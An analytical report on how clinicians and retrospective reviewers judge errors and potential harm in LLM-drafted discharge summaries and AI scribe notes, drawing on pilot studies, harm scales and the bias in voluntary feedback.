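# Assessing the safety of AI-generated medical text: treating clinicians and retrospective reviewers

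## The text, its errors and the two kinds of reviewer

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write first versions of documents that clinicians used to write themselves, such as summaries of hospital stays, notes of consultations and replies to patients' messages. A draft is the model's text before a clinician edits it. Drafts contain errors, a few of them dangerous, so someone has to judge how safe they are. Researchers have mostly relied on either the treating clinician, who is responsible for the patient when the draft appears and can assess it during care, or a reviewer who never treated the patient and assesses the draft afterwards from the record. Each knows things that the other does not, and this affects which errors they report.

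### What the drafts are for and how a model writes them

A discharge summary is the document a hospital sends on when a patient leaves. The US federal rule on hospital records, eCFR's *42 CFR 482.24*, requires it to cover the outcome of the stay, where the patient goes next and arrangements for follow-up care. It usually also lists diagnoses, medications, allergies and test results. The section called the hospital course describes what happened during the stay.

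The main readers of a discharge summary are the clinicians who take over the patient's care. A summary can satisfy the hospital physician who signs it and still lack what the next doctor needs. The 106 outpatient physicians in Germany interviewed for *What do readers need?* gave top priority to prompt arrival, a clear plan for treatment and diagnosis, and a coherent rationale. Many of the 20 US physicians interviewed for *Primary Care Physicians’ Perspectives on High-Quality Discharge Summaries* wished that hospital writers would "imagine you're me!"

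Discharge summaries are slow to write because the information is scattered. According to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, a single clinician, who may not have seen the whole stay, has to search several sources, including admission notes, ward round entries, operation notes and results.

A language model can do this gathering in several ways. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, describe a tool from Stanford that starts with only the admission note and the last progress note (the physicians' daily entry). It then goes through the remaining progress notes in date order, adds what matters from each, and tags every new statement with the note it came from. Finally, the model looks for unsupported claims and turns the tags into citations. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating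 Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, describe a tool built by the electronic record company Epic Systems. Because the models of the time could not take in a whole chart at once, it condensed each long note, merged the results into daily summaries, and then extracted the differences between one day and the next. These summaries of summaries often put events in the wrong order, and Small and colleagues note that newer models no longer need the workaround.

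An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and writes a visit note from the transcript. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes scribes as perhaps the most rapidly adopted clinical AI tools of the past two years. A finding that the doctor saw but did not say aloud will be missing from the transcript, so the model has no basis for including it in the note. When a model drafts a reply to a patient, it works from the patient's message and often parts of the record. The clinician can edit, discard or send the draft. The patient who reads the reply may have no way to spot a mistake.

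### One invented patient

Mrs. Hale, an invented patient, is 71 and takes apixaban, a blood thinner, because an irregular heart rhythm puts her at risk of stroke. She comes into hospital with black stools. The team finds a bleeding stomach ulcer, treats it and stops the apixaban. A chest X-ray on admission shows a small nodule in her lung, and the radiologist advises a CT scan. The evening before she leaves, her physician writes her discharge plan, which is to restart apixaban in 14 days and have her family doctor repeat the blood count in a week.

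The next morning brings two pieces of news that nobody writes down. Mrs. Hale mentions that she has been taking her husband's ibuprofen, a painkiller that can cause ulcers. She has also decided to stay with her daughter in another city, where a different doctor will have to do the blood count. The model, meanwhile, produced this draft overnight:

> 71-year-old woman with an irregular heart rhythm who presented with black stools. Endoscopy showed a bleeding duodenal ulcer. She recovered well after treatment of her stomach ulcer. Restart apixaban in 4 days. Cardiology appointment on June 12. Her family doctor will repeat the blood count in one week.

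| What is wrong | Kind of error | What a reviewer needs in order to see it |
|---|---|---|
| The ulcer is in the duodenum in one sentence and in the stomach in the next | Inaccuracy | The draft alone shows the contradiction; the chart settles it |
| Apixaban in 4 days instead of 14 | Inaccuracy | The chart |
| No mention of the lung nodule | Omission | The chart |
| A cardiology appointment that nobody made | Hallucination | The chart, which has no trace of it |
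| No mention of the ibuprofen | Omission | Knowledge of the morning's conversation |
| The wrong doctor for the blood count | None by the chart; an inaccuracy to her physician | Knowledge of the morning's conversation |

An omission is clinically relevant information that the draft leaves out. An inaccuracy misreports something in the source, and a hallucination has no basis in the source. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) classed an error as an inaccuracy if the correct value was somewhere in the original note and as a hallucination if it was not. In one inaccuracy their reviewers found, the summary reported a positive result on a bedside test for the cause of dizziness when the note had a negative one. In one hallucination, the summary included follow-up visits with rheumatology and neurology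 that were not in the note.

Other researchers classify errors differently. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, studied notes that a model wrote from consultation transcripts and counted sentences that contradict the transcript as a type of hallucination. Grolleau and colleagues group contradictions and fabrications together as errors of commission. Hallucination rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

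Very few errors are as obvious from the text alone as Mrs. Hale's two ulcers. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study with simulated primary care records, one machine-written summary attributed a higher dose of diabetes medicine to "worsening control" of the disease. That is a common reason for raising a dose, and the sentence reads well. A reviewer had to go back to the full record to find that the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the lower one. One summary in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* contained a plausible one-word error, describing the narrowing of a heart valve as "severe" instead of "moderate."

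The errors in the bottom two rows of the table are harder to catch because a reviewer cannot find them from the chart. All three error types depend on the reference standard, which is the material a reviewer checks a draft against. The line about the family doctor is correct according to the chart but wrong given what Mrs. Hale's physician knows, and it could leave nobody checking whether she is bleeding again. Conversely, if the physician added the ibuprofen to the summary, a later reviewer with only the chart would find no basis for it and could record a hallucination.

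Something similar happened in the emergency department study, where the model sometimes added advice on when to return to hospital. This advice was often appropriate for the patient, but Williams and colleagues counted it as hallucination because their protocol used the original note as the standard and the note did not contain it. The most common kind of hallucination, with 15 instances, occurred because the hospital had blacked out identifying details in the notes for research and the model filled the gaps. A physician using the tool on an intact note would not have seen this error.

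### Potential harm

An error count gives an omitted lung nodule the same weight as an omitted normal test result. Researchers therefore also rate potential harm, which is the harm a reviewer thinks the unedited draft could cause. This harm is usually hypothetical, because a clinician normally edits the draft before anyone acts on it.

Williams and colleagues used a scale from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body. The scale originally graded harm that patients had suffered, and they reworded it to cover harm that an error could cause. One senior emergency physician scored every error in the summaries by GPT-4, a 2023 model.

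| Score | Potential for |
|---|---|
| 0 | No harm |
| 1 | Emotional distress or inconvenience, such as brief anxiety or mild discomfort |
| 2 | Additional treatment |
| 3 | Temporary injury, bodily or psychological |
| 4 | Permanent harm: lifelong injury or greater susceptibility to disease |
| 5 | Lifelong injury or disfigurement |
| 6 | Severe permanent harm |
| 7 | Death |

Levels 4 and 5 both include lifelong injury, so two careful reviewers could easily disagree over which to assign. A few grave errors barely change the mean score when most errors are trivial. The mean across all errors was 0.57, below the level of inconvenience, but one of the same 100 summaries gave a patient with migraine a diagnosis of vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", which the physician scored at 6.

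The scale grades how severe the harm would be, not how likely it is. In Mrs. Hale's case, the invented cardiology appointment would almost certainly waste somebody's time but would probably do nothing worse. Restarting apixaban ten days early could cause a fatal bleed, but it might well not. Omitting the nodule could delay a cancer diagnosis, but many nodules are harmless and another doctor might find it. With a single score, the reviewer has to either ignore likelihood or factor it into the severity grade without saying so.

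*MedAgentBrief*, the conference abstract on the Stanford pilot of the drafting tool, reports that physicians rated both the severity and the likelihood of harm. Of 100 unedited drafts, they rated nine as unlikely to cause mild harm and one as extremely likely to cause it. Severity ratings alone would not distinguish these ten drafts. Asgari and colleagues also rate likelihood and consequence separately, then combine them into a risk rating. But their likelihood is how often an error appears in the notes, whereas the Stanford physicians estimated the chance that a particular draft would hurt someone. The two measures are not interchangeable, because an error can be rare and still be almost sure to injure when it occurs.

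### Five features of a review

In treating-clinician review, the treating clinician assesses the text during care, either in a prospective study or in routine use. In retrospective adjudication, reviewers who did not treat the patient assess the text after the episode of care, working from the record or a transcript. The two typically differ in five ways.

The obvious difference between the studies is who judged the text. At Stanford, 11 hospital physicians judged drafts about their own patients. In the emergency department study, two resident physicians independently reviewed each summary, and a senior physician settled the disagreements they could not resolve.

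The Stanford tool wrote its drafts at midnight and the hospital emailed them to the physicians each day, so the physicians read them amid their other work. Adjudicators can usually take longer. They may also know how the case turned out, which can affect their judgment of what the draft should have contained (hindsight bias).

The two kinds of reviewer also check the text against different reference standards. A treating clinician has the chart and her own memory, which nobody else can inspect. Adjudicators need a written record, which was a single emergency note for Williams and colleagues and a transcript for Asgari and colleagues. Grolleau and colleagues tried a much narrower standard, in which senior physicians picked three key facts per patient from the human-written discharge summary and reviewers checked only whether the draft included them. This makes the task quick and concrete,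 but reviewers miss every omission outside those three facts.

Reviews also differ in which drafts they cover. Williams and colleagues randomly selected 100 emergency visits. Stanford's pilot covered 384 discharges, and the 100 rated drafts were those on which physicians chose to send feedback.

Finally, reviewers differ in whether they know that a machine wrote the text. A treating physician who uses a drafting tool knows. Adjudicators can work blind if they also see human-written text, which keeps their opinions of AI from biasing the scores in either direction. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital without knowing which ones were AI-generated.

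These features usually occur together, but researchers can choose them separately. In particular, the timing of a review does not determine its independence. While developing their prompt, the physicians on Small and colleagues' team tested the tool on patients they had recently treated, so they knew the patients but judged the text after the fact. For the main experiment, the team used completed cases but imposed time pressure something like that of a ward. Residents had ten minutes with the record and three minutes to edit each hospital course, without knowing whether a physician or a model had written it. Independent hospital physicians then compared the results. The Stanford pilot used independent reviewers during live care. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, when a treating physician rated one draft as likely to cause moderate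 harm, two independent investigators examined it immediately and decided that the instruction at issue posed no risk.

### Review as safeguard and review as measurement

A treating clinician who reviews a draft protects the patient by correcting the text, and also learns how safe the draft was. If she reports what she learned, researchers have a measurement of the draft's safety. Hospitals mainly want the protection. Veeva's *The accuracy and efficacy of large language model written hospital course summaries* describes a trial of drafted hospital courses in which the text enters the medical record only after the treating physician has reviewed and confirmed it.

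Suppose Mrs. Hale's physician catches every error in the draft. The physician changes 4 days to 14, deletes the appointment, adds the nodule and the ibuprofen, names the right doctor and signs. The safeguard has worked, but if the hospital keeps only the signed version and the physician doesn't fill in a form, no evidence remains that the draft was dangerous.

Keeping both versions is of limited help, because the size of an edit indicates how much work the clinician did but only loosely how much danger she removed. Small and colleagues measured editing by the smallest number of character changes that turns one text into the other. By that measure, correcting the apixaban date, the most urgent correction in the draft, counts as one change, while rewording a clumsy but harmless sentence might count as fifty.

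Researchers also blur the two jobs when they interpret what clinicians report. The Stanford physicians noted omissions in 25 of the 100 drafts, and the published paper, as TechTarget quotes it, offers the reassurance that these "were identifiable during physician review". This supports physician review as a safeguard, but it is irrelevant to what harm the unedited drafts could have done. It is also almost true by definition, because physicians can report only the omissions they notice.

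Retrospective adjudication, such as Williams and colleagues' review of visits from 2012 to 2023, comes too late to protect the patients involved. However, their reviewers recorded each error with a reason, so other researchers can question the count. A blank error form from a treating clinician is much harder to interpret. She may have found nothing wrong, corrected an error without reporting it, or accepted the draft without checking it closely enough (automation bias).

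## Studies in which treating physicians rated drafts during care

Before Stanford piloted its drafting tool, MedAgentBrief, researchers had mostly judged machine-written hospital courses on completed cases, and Grolleau and colleagues had evaluated MedAgentBrief that way too. In the pilot, the treating physicians judged the drafts while they still needed the text.

### The Stanford pilot

The pilot ran from August 1 to October 11, 2025, on a single medical unit. According to Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*, this was a 24-bed unit at Sequoia Hospital, where 11 Stanford hospitalists (physicians who specialize in caring for hospital inpatients) looked after the patients. The physicians could use, edit or ignore the nightly drafts, which came with a feedback form.

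Over ten weeks, the tool wrote 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges. Physicians used its text in 219 of the final summaries (57%). They sent feedback on 100 drafts, 88 from discharges where they had used the text and 12 from the 165 where they had not. Most of the ratings are therefore of drafts that a physician had thought good enough to use. The unit also treated less severely ill patients, whose stays are presumably easier to summarize.

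The physicians graded the severity of potential harm on another AHRQ scale, which has grades for mild harm, moderate harm, severe harm and death. They also estimated how likely the harm was.

| Physician's rating of the unedited draft | Drafts (of 100) |
|---|---|
| No potential for harm | 88 |
| Mild harm, unlikely | 9 |
| Mild harm, likely | 1 |
| Mild harm, extremely likely | 1 |
| Moderate harm, likely | 1 |
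| Severe harm or death | 0 |

Stanford's news story reports 21 drafts with potential for mild harm, which is impossible if 88 of the 100 had none. The figure may be a mistake for 11, the sum of the three mild-harm rows.

The physicians reported omissions in 25 drafts, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They saw potential for harm in only 12 drafts, so they must have considered at least 13 of the drafts with omissions harmless.

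epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), a synopsis of the published paper, lists three common reasons for such omissions: the event happened after the tool had written the overnight draft, the laboratory or pathology result was in a part of the record that the tool did not read, or the model had the detail but did not identify it as important. A reviewer who compared each draft with the notes that the model received would count only the last group as errors. The treating physicians compared the draft with what the summary had to contain at discharge, so they counted all three. Their count is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how much its physicians will have to add, but it is a poor guide to how well the model summarizes what it reads.

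The physicians also used "omission" loosely. According to the paper, as quoted by TechTarget, their comments fell into three groups: missing discharge plans for stable chronic conditions, incomplete accounts of diagnostic uncertainty, and too little emphasis on details that the draft did mention. A retrospective adjudicator with a checklist would probably have marked the details in the last group as present.

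According to the paper, the omissions "did not alter immediate management decisions," but they could still affect later care. For example, a physician may treat a patient for pneumonia while still suspecting a tumor behind it, and the draft may mention only pneumonia. Treatment on the ward stays the same because the physician knows about the possible tumor, but the family doctor may see no reason to order another scan. A hospitalist rating such an omission has to imagine how someone new to the case would read the text, which is difficult when she already knows what is missing.

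The physicians reported no citation errors, according to epocrates. A physician can find a wrong citation only by opening the source note, so zero reports could mean that the citations were right or that few physicians checked them.

### The antibiotic case

The only draft that a physician rated as likely to cause moderate harm correctly said that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. But Stanford reports that the draft omitted that the patient had already completed a nine-day course of treatment, and that the oral antibiotic was meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition.

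Doctors often begin treating a serious infection intravenously and finish the course with tablets. A family doctor who read this draft could easily mistake the tablets for the end of such a course. She might then stop them once the infection seemed to have cleared, leaving the patient without protection. She might also believe that the patient still had an infection that had already cleared.

This was the draft that the two independent investigators then cleared. The "clinical directive," as TechTarget puts it, posed no risk in their view.

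The physician may have been overcautious in calling harm "likely". The patient was supposed to take the oral antibiotic, so anyone who followed the draft would have treated the patient correctly. Harm would have occurred only if the next doctor misunderstood the reason for the tablets, acted on that misunderstanding and didn't check with anyone. Other parts of a discharge summary, such as the medication list, might have prevented this. A physician who knows the whole story may also overestimate the danger of leaving part of it out.

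Alternatively, the investigators may have lacked context. The danger of stopping the preventive antibiotic depends on the other condition, how long the patient needed protection and who was going to take over the care. The treating physician presumably knew these things, but outside reviewers could learn them only from her or from the record, which does not always include plans that seem obvious to the ward team.

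The two assessments may not conflict. The physician rated what could follow from the unedited text, while the investigators, if TechTarget's wording is exact, assessed only the directive. An instruction can be correct and still come with an explanation that misleads the next doctor. One way to test the physician's rating would have been to give the draft to a few outpatient doctors who had never seen the chart and ask them why the patient was taking the tablets and when they would stop the treatment. If most had answered correctly, the rating would look too high.

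The review was also one-sided. A report of moderate harm prompted it, and neither Stanford nor TechTarget describes a second look at any of the 88 drafts that physicians rated harmless. Investigating the reported danger first was a sensible precaution, but as a check on the ratings, the review could only reduce the reported harm. If a physician had missed a wrong dose and ticked "no harm," the draft would have stayed among the 88. If the investigators had also read a random 20 of those drafts and found one dangerous error, the best estimate for all 88 would have been about four such errors, more than the single moderate-harm rating they were called in to examine.

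### Physicians who rated notes of their own visits

A physician should be better able to judge a draft visit note than a draft hospital course, because she was present for the whole conversation the note covers, while a hospital course condenses days of care by many people. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The team asked each physician to rate ten drafts on each of two days. Most rated fewer than 20 despite repeated reminders, and together they rated 356, or 4.7% of the notes.

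Physicians took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form, which asked about four kinds of error. If they found one, they rated its potential harm from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

| Error | What the physician had to decide | Drafts with the error (of 356) | Drafts with a rating of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Is something missing that I would have put in if I had written the note without AI? | 64 (18%) | 7 |
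| Hallucination | Did the AI make up something that nobody discussed? | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | Did the AI misattribute or wrongly include something from the visit? | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | Could the wording or a gap lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group? | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained at least one error rated 4 or 5. In one, the AI added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not planned. Another wrongly told the patient to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. Omissions were the most common error, but physicians rated a larger share of hallucinations 4 or 5 (9 of 41, compared with 7 of 64 omissions). With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance.

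Physicians answer the omission question by their own standards, so one who writes long notes will find more missing from the same draft than one who writes short notes, and neither is wrong. The harm scores also depended heavily on individual judgment. Among the published examples, a false statement that the patient was on methadone received a 3, and a false statement that the patient had diabetes received a 4. Each physician may have had good reasons specific to the patient, but nobody else can check those reasons from the score.

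Judgments of harm seem to have affected the error count too. Taylor and colleagues include advice on substance abuse that the physician had never given among their examples of errors rated 0. Yet in their tally a 0 means "no concerns," and the 41 drafts counted as having hallucinations are exactly those rated 1 to 5. An invented passage that a physician thought harmless therefore appears to have been left out of the 11.5%, although an error count kept separate from harm would include it.

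The scribe's vendor also supplied the share of words that physicians changed in 960 of the notes. The median was 9%, and physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Among the ear, nose and throat specialists, heavy editing did not indicate bad drafts. They gave all 26 drafts they rated a perfect score, but changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 of their notes that had editing data. Family physicians reported errors in some of their drafts but changed only 8.3% of the words. The specialists may have rewritten sound text to suit their own style, or they may have added material whose absence they didn't consider an error. The edit data don't show which explanation is right.

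Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians were volunteers and early adopters who rated their own visits, and that the team did not formally validate the form. But the pilot asked for ratings of most of the notes from particular clinic days, which gave physicians less room to pick memorable drafts than an open invitation to comment would have.

### What the treating physician knows

The main argument for asking the treating physician is that she knows the patient, which is essential for judging some errors. Without a recording, only the people in the room can say whether a physician recommended aspirin for an ankle. The Stanford physicians who found diagnostic uncertainty missing likewise knew which diagnoses they had still been considering, whether or not they had written them all down.

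Hospital patients, however, often change doctors. April Liang, a Stanford hospitalist and one of the pilot's authors, told Stanford that the drafts helped her most with complex patients with long hospital stays whom she met shortly before discharge. One draft drew her attention to a patient's anemia, which was not central to the hospital stay but which the primary care team needed to know about. She said the draft highlighted things "that I wasn't fully aware of."

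This is good evidence that the tool is useful, but it is also a problem for the safety ratings. A physician who learns of the anemia from the draft cannot tell from memory whether the draft describes it correctly, and she would not have noticed if the draft had left it out. She is therefore least able to judge a draft from her own knowledge when it helps her most. She can check the older notes, and the tool's citations make that quicker, but then she is working from the record like a retrospective adjudicator, with less time and having already read the draft's version.

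Mrs. Hale's case shows the same limits if a new hospitalist takes over on her last morning in the hospital. She tells him about the ibuprofen and the move to her daughter's city, so he would correct two problems that no later reader could find from the chart. But he did not read the X-ray report on admission, so he could easily sign off on a draft that leaves out the lung nodule, an omission any careful reader of the chart would catch.

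This may partly explain why the Stanford physicians reported hallucinations in only 2% of drafts and the Davis physicians in 11.5%. The tools, tasks and dates differed, and Stanford's tool checked its own text for unsupported claims, so much of the gap probably reflects a real difference in hallucination rates. But a physician can readily recognize an invented sentence about a conversation they took part in an hour ago, whereas a hospitalist who arrived on day eight of a stay can't check an invented event on day two from memory.

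A treating physician's memory of a visit fades. Half of the Davis ratings came within 3.9 hours of the visit, but a quarter came after more than 21 hours, by which time the physician may have seen another full clinic. Regular use of scribes could make this worse. Medical Economics (2026) mentions anecdotal reports of clinicians who do not recognize their own notes or do not remember a patient at the next visit. The concern is reasonable because writing a note makes a physician go over the visit again, and without that review her memory may become a weaker standard for checking the draft.

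### Self-reports and time logs

Treating physicians' estimates of time saved can be checked against the electronic record, which logs how long they work on a document, but there is no independent record for checking their ratings of harm. The Stanford pilot collected both the time estimates and the harm ratings.

The physicians believed the tool saved them more than ten minutes per discharge summary, according to Stanford, and nearly a third put the saving above 15 minutes, according to TechTarget. Seven physicians had logged times from before the pilot, and five of them became faster. The largest logged saving was 2.9 minutes, from 10.7 to 7.8 minutes per summary, and could be due to chance. The 10.7 minutes logged before the pilot was already less than the 15 minutes some physicians believed they had saved. The other two physicians became slower, by up to 1.5 minutes.

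The log probably misses some of the work, because it measured time in the discharge summary, and a physician may spend much longer reading older notes before she starts to type. Liang estimates that a summary takes her 15 to 30 minutes in all. If the drafts spared physicians some of that reading, some of the time savings missing from the log may have been real. The researchers' explanation is that checking and revising a text feels like less effort than writing one. Physicians' burnout scores fell during the pilot from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, which fits that explanation, though scores rose for two of the ten who answered the survey.

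This does not prove that the same physicians underestimated harm. They reported omissions in a quarter of the drafts, so they did read them critically. But relief at having less to write may have influenced their estimates of time, and it could also influence their judgments of safety. The researchers could detect the discrepancy in the time estimates by comparing them with a log, but they had no similar way to check judgments of harm.

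In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to a control group that worked as usual without a scribe. Over two months, physicians with Nabla cut their average writing time by 41 seconds per note, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The control group also became 18 seconds faster. Without a control group, as in Stanford's study, the full 41 seconds would have looked like the tool's effect. DAX users showed no significant gain over the control group. A study of logged use at five US hospitals over more than two years also found only modest time savings, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*.

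The same trial measured errors by survey. Physicians rated how often they encountered clinically significant inaccuracies on a five-point scale, and the averages were 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, which corresponds to "occasionally." According to UCLA Health, the most common problems were omissions and wrong pronouns. In *One note in three*, an audit of three commercial scribes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) class the trial's results as errors reported by survey rather than found by auditing notes.

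"Occasionally" does not correspond to a fixed error rate. The physicians used the two scribes in roughly 15,000 visits. If the word meant one note in 100, about 150 notes contained a clinically significant inaccuracy, and if it meant one in 20, about 760 did. Physicians also had to summarize weeks of notes in one answer, and they could include only the errors they had noticed. The two products' averages were nearly identical, which may mean that they are equally accurate or that the question is too coarse to separate them.

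Random assignment allowed Lukac and colleagues to compare writing times with and without a scribe, but the control group had no drafts to rate. The survey therefore cannot show whether notes contain more errors with a scribe than without one. The trial also recorded one mild adverse event. This was actual harm that occurred after physicians had the chance to correct the drafts, so it is not comparable with the Stanford and Davis ratings of the harm that uncorrected text could cause.

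The physicians who answered may not have been typical either. The trial's preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, says the team recruited through department-wide emails and referrals from department leaders. Physicians who respond to such invitations may be more patient with a new tool than colleagues who don't respond.

Interviews suggest that users can have a good overall impression of AI-generated notes and still have many complaints about their accuracy. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, 11 of 19 comments on the general quality of the notes were positive, but 28 of 33 comments on accuracy and 16 of 21 on completeness were negative. A survey of only physicians' overall satisfaction with the notes could miss these complaints. However, people talk more readily about mistakes than about correct sentences, and the number of negative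 comments doesn't show how many notes contain errors.

Clinicians can also audit individual notes, so they do not have to remember weeks of work. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians checked random notes of their own and reported the errors. They found that hallucinations and omissions were infrequent and considered the scribe safe as long as someone examined each note before submission. The paper justifies self-audit on the grounds that independent validation is difficult, because the scribes' algorithms are proprietary and differ between products. This is unconvincing, because a reviewer can compare a note with a recording of the visit without knowing how the scribe works. Taylor and colleagues propose a similar comparison as the next step for their own form, with several reviewers checking each note against the transcript.

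## Voluntary feedback and the drafts nobody rated

Physicians rated 100 drafts at Stanford and 356 at Davis, and in both pilots most drafts went unrated. Once a tool is in routine use, a hospital may have only voluntary feedback, which consists of ratings or comments that clinicians choose to give on drafts. Estimating a harm rate from this feedback requires an assumption about the drafts that received none.

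### Comments on an AI scribe in San Francisco

In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, typed into the app of the AI scribe Abridge between June 2024 and October 2025. The physicians had chosen to use the scribe and could write whatever they liked about the note for a particular visit.

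The data cover 50,123 visits and 470 physicians. Only 467 of the visits (0.93%) have a comment. All the comments came from 55 physicians, one of whom wrote 151, about a third of the total.

The team used software to group comments with similar meanings, then read the groups and removed 77 that were praise, sentence fragments or other text irrelevant to safety. The software sorted the remaining 390 into eight groups.

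| Group | Comments (of 390) | Typical complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 72 (18.5%) | Misspelled drug names, wrong doses or treatment plans |
| Sleep medicine | 67 (17.2%) | Missing symptoms of sleep disorders, missing phone number for the sleep center |
| Wording and references to patients | 61 (15.6%) | Awkward wording, misspelled names, wrong pronouns |
| Discussions during the visit | 59 (15.1%) | Gaps in the account of talks about surgery, diagnoses or examination findings |
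| Misattribution | 37 (9.5%) | Statements attributed to the wrong person, wrong past diagnoses |
| Formatting | 34 (8.7%) | Text in the wrong section, disorganized notes |
| Assessment and plan | 32 (8.2%) | Missing or misplaced information |
| Patient's history, assessment and plan | 28 (7.2%) | Missing diagnoses and earlier medications, problems that nobody had discussed |

Some of the medication complaints are clearly about safety. For example, physicians reported that the scribe gave too little detail on how to taper a drug. But the team removed comments in whole groups, so those that remained include complaints about layout and overly formal language. The 390 comments are therefore not a count of dangerous errors, and they have no ratings of potential harm.

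If a hospital ranked problems by the number of comments, sleep medicine would come second. Dai and colleagues think the sleep medicine comments reflect a single specialist who commented often. These comments are good evidence that the scribe left out sleep schedules and phone numbers in that specialist's visits, but they don't show that it does worse in sleep medicine than in cardiology, because cardiologists may have had just as much trouble without writing about it. The comments that the team removed included 22 that praised the scribe for getting the "s" right in "restless legs syndrome."

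The team tried to limit the influence of frequent commenters by keeping at most ten comments per physician, choosing those closest in meaning to that physician's average comment. The sleep group shrank to 13 comments but did not disappear, as expected, since a sleep specialist's ten most typical comments will be about sleep. The cap applied to only five physicians, yet it cut the number of comments from 390 to 101. If both totals cover the same period, those five physicians wrote about 339 of the 390 comments (87%), and the other commenters wrote about one each.

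Counting the physicians who report a problem would be more informative. One specialist's 67 comments would then count once, and a wrong dose that six physicians each mentioned once would count six times.

### Why silence is not evidence of safety

In the San Francisco data, 390 of 50,123 visits (0.8%) have safety-related comments, which make up 84% of the 467 comments. Neither the reassuring 0.8% nor the alarming 84% is an estimate of how many notes contain errors. Using 0.8% as the error rate means assuming that every note without a comment was correct, and using 84% means assuming that the few notes with comments were typical.

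The Davis pilot gives a rough idea of how misleading the low figure could be. Of the 356 notes physicians rated for Taylor and colleagues, 114 (32%) had at least one error scored above zero for potential harm. If the San Francisco notes were similar, about 16,000 of them contained such an error, and physicians commented on about 2% of these. The patients and physicians were different, so this is only an illustration. But even if errors were a tenth as common in San Francisco as at Davis, physicians would have left about three-quarters of the faulty notes without a comment.

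Dai and colleagues warn that a lack of feedback does not imply a lack of safety concerns, because physicians may correct an error without reporting it. Physicians have to write reports in the middle of a clinic, and the reports mostly help other patients later. Like a blank error form, missing feedback can also mean that the physician found nothing wrong or did not look closely.

The same hospital system surveyed users of several scribes and received 428 responses from 279 physicians. Some praised the accuracy of the notes, while others described invented diagnoses, examination findings and medication recommendations, and incorrect immunization records. Far more physicians answered the survey than used the comment box. But only 50 of the 279 used Abridge, so the survey does not show what most of the 415 silent physicians thought.

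### How drafts drop out of the count

A dangerous error appears in a harm rate only if a physician opens the draft, notices the error and sends feedback. Drafts can drop out of this process for reasons related to their quality.

| Selection step | Effect on the measured harm rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which drafts physicians open | Either way | The rate falls if they skip drafts about complicated patients and rises if they skip drafts about simple ones |
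| Which drafts physicians use | Down | They prefer to use good drafts, and they mostly rate drafts they have used |
| Which physicians respond | Either way | Enthusiasts may overlook faults, while annoyed or unusually careful physicians report more of them |
| Which errors physicians correct without a report | Down | The draft was faulty, but its error never enters the data |

At Stanford, physicians received the drafts by email every day whether or not they wanted them, so some drafts may have gone unread. Another Stanford pilot largely avoided this problem because clinicians generated the summaries themselves and presumably looked at them. Even so, the pilot's 26 physicians, nurses and other staff commented on only 124 (16%) of the 783 summaries they generated, according to *An LLM Pipeline to Elevate the Clinician Voice*.

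Stanford physicians were much more likely to rate a draft if they had used it. They rated 88 of the 219 drafts they used (40.2%) but only 12 of the 165 they did not use (7.3%). The conference abstract, *MedAgentBrief*, gives 40.2% as the share for all 100 rated drafts, which makes the feedback look more complete than it was, because physicians rated drafts for only 26% of the 384 discharges.

The few unused drafts with ratings may not be typical either. A physician who discards a draft may be more likely to fill in the form if she found something alarming in it than if she had already written the summary. If so, the 12 rated drafts were worse than the other 153 unused ones, which would partly offset the bias from physicians' usual tendency to rate drafts they like.

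Physicians also choose which of their own drafts to comment on. A blank comment box mostly attracts complaints, whereas the Stanford form let physicians record that a draft had no potential for harm. When physicians give no feedback on sound drafts, the share of faulty drafts among those with feedback rises. This can affect Stanford's published rates, which leave out drafts without feedback. The 0.8% from San Francisco is unaffected because every visit without a comment was counted as free of errors. That rate can only be too low, except where comments were mistaken or had little to do with safety.

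### What 100 ratings can rule out

None of the 100 rated Stanford drafts received a rating of severe harm or death. To see how much this rules out, suppose that the 100 ratings are a random sample of independent cases and that physicians would give such a rating to a share *p* of all drafts. The chance that none of the 100 receives one is then

(1 − *p*)^100.

If *p* is 1%, this chance is 37%, so a clean result would be unsurprising. At 2% it is 13%, and at 3% it is just under 5%. The chance falls to 5% when *p* is 2.95%, a value statisticians call the 95% upper limit. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases.

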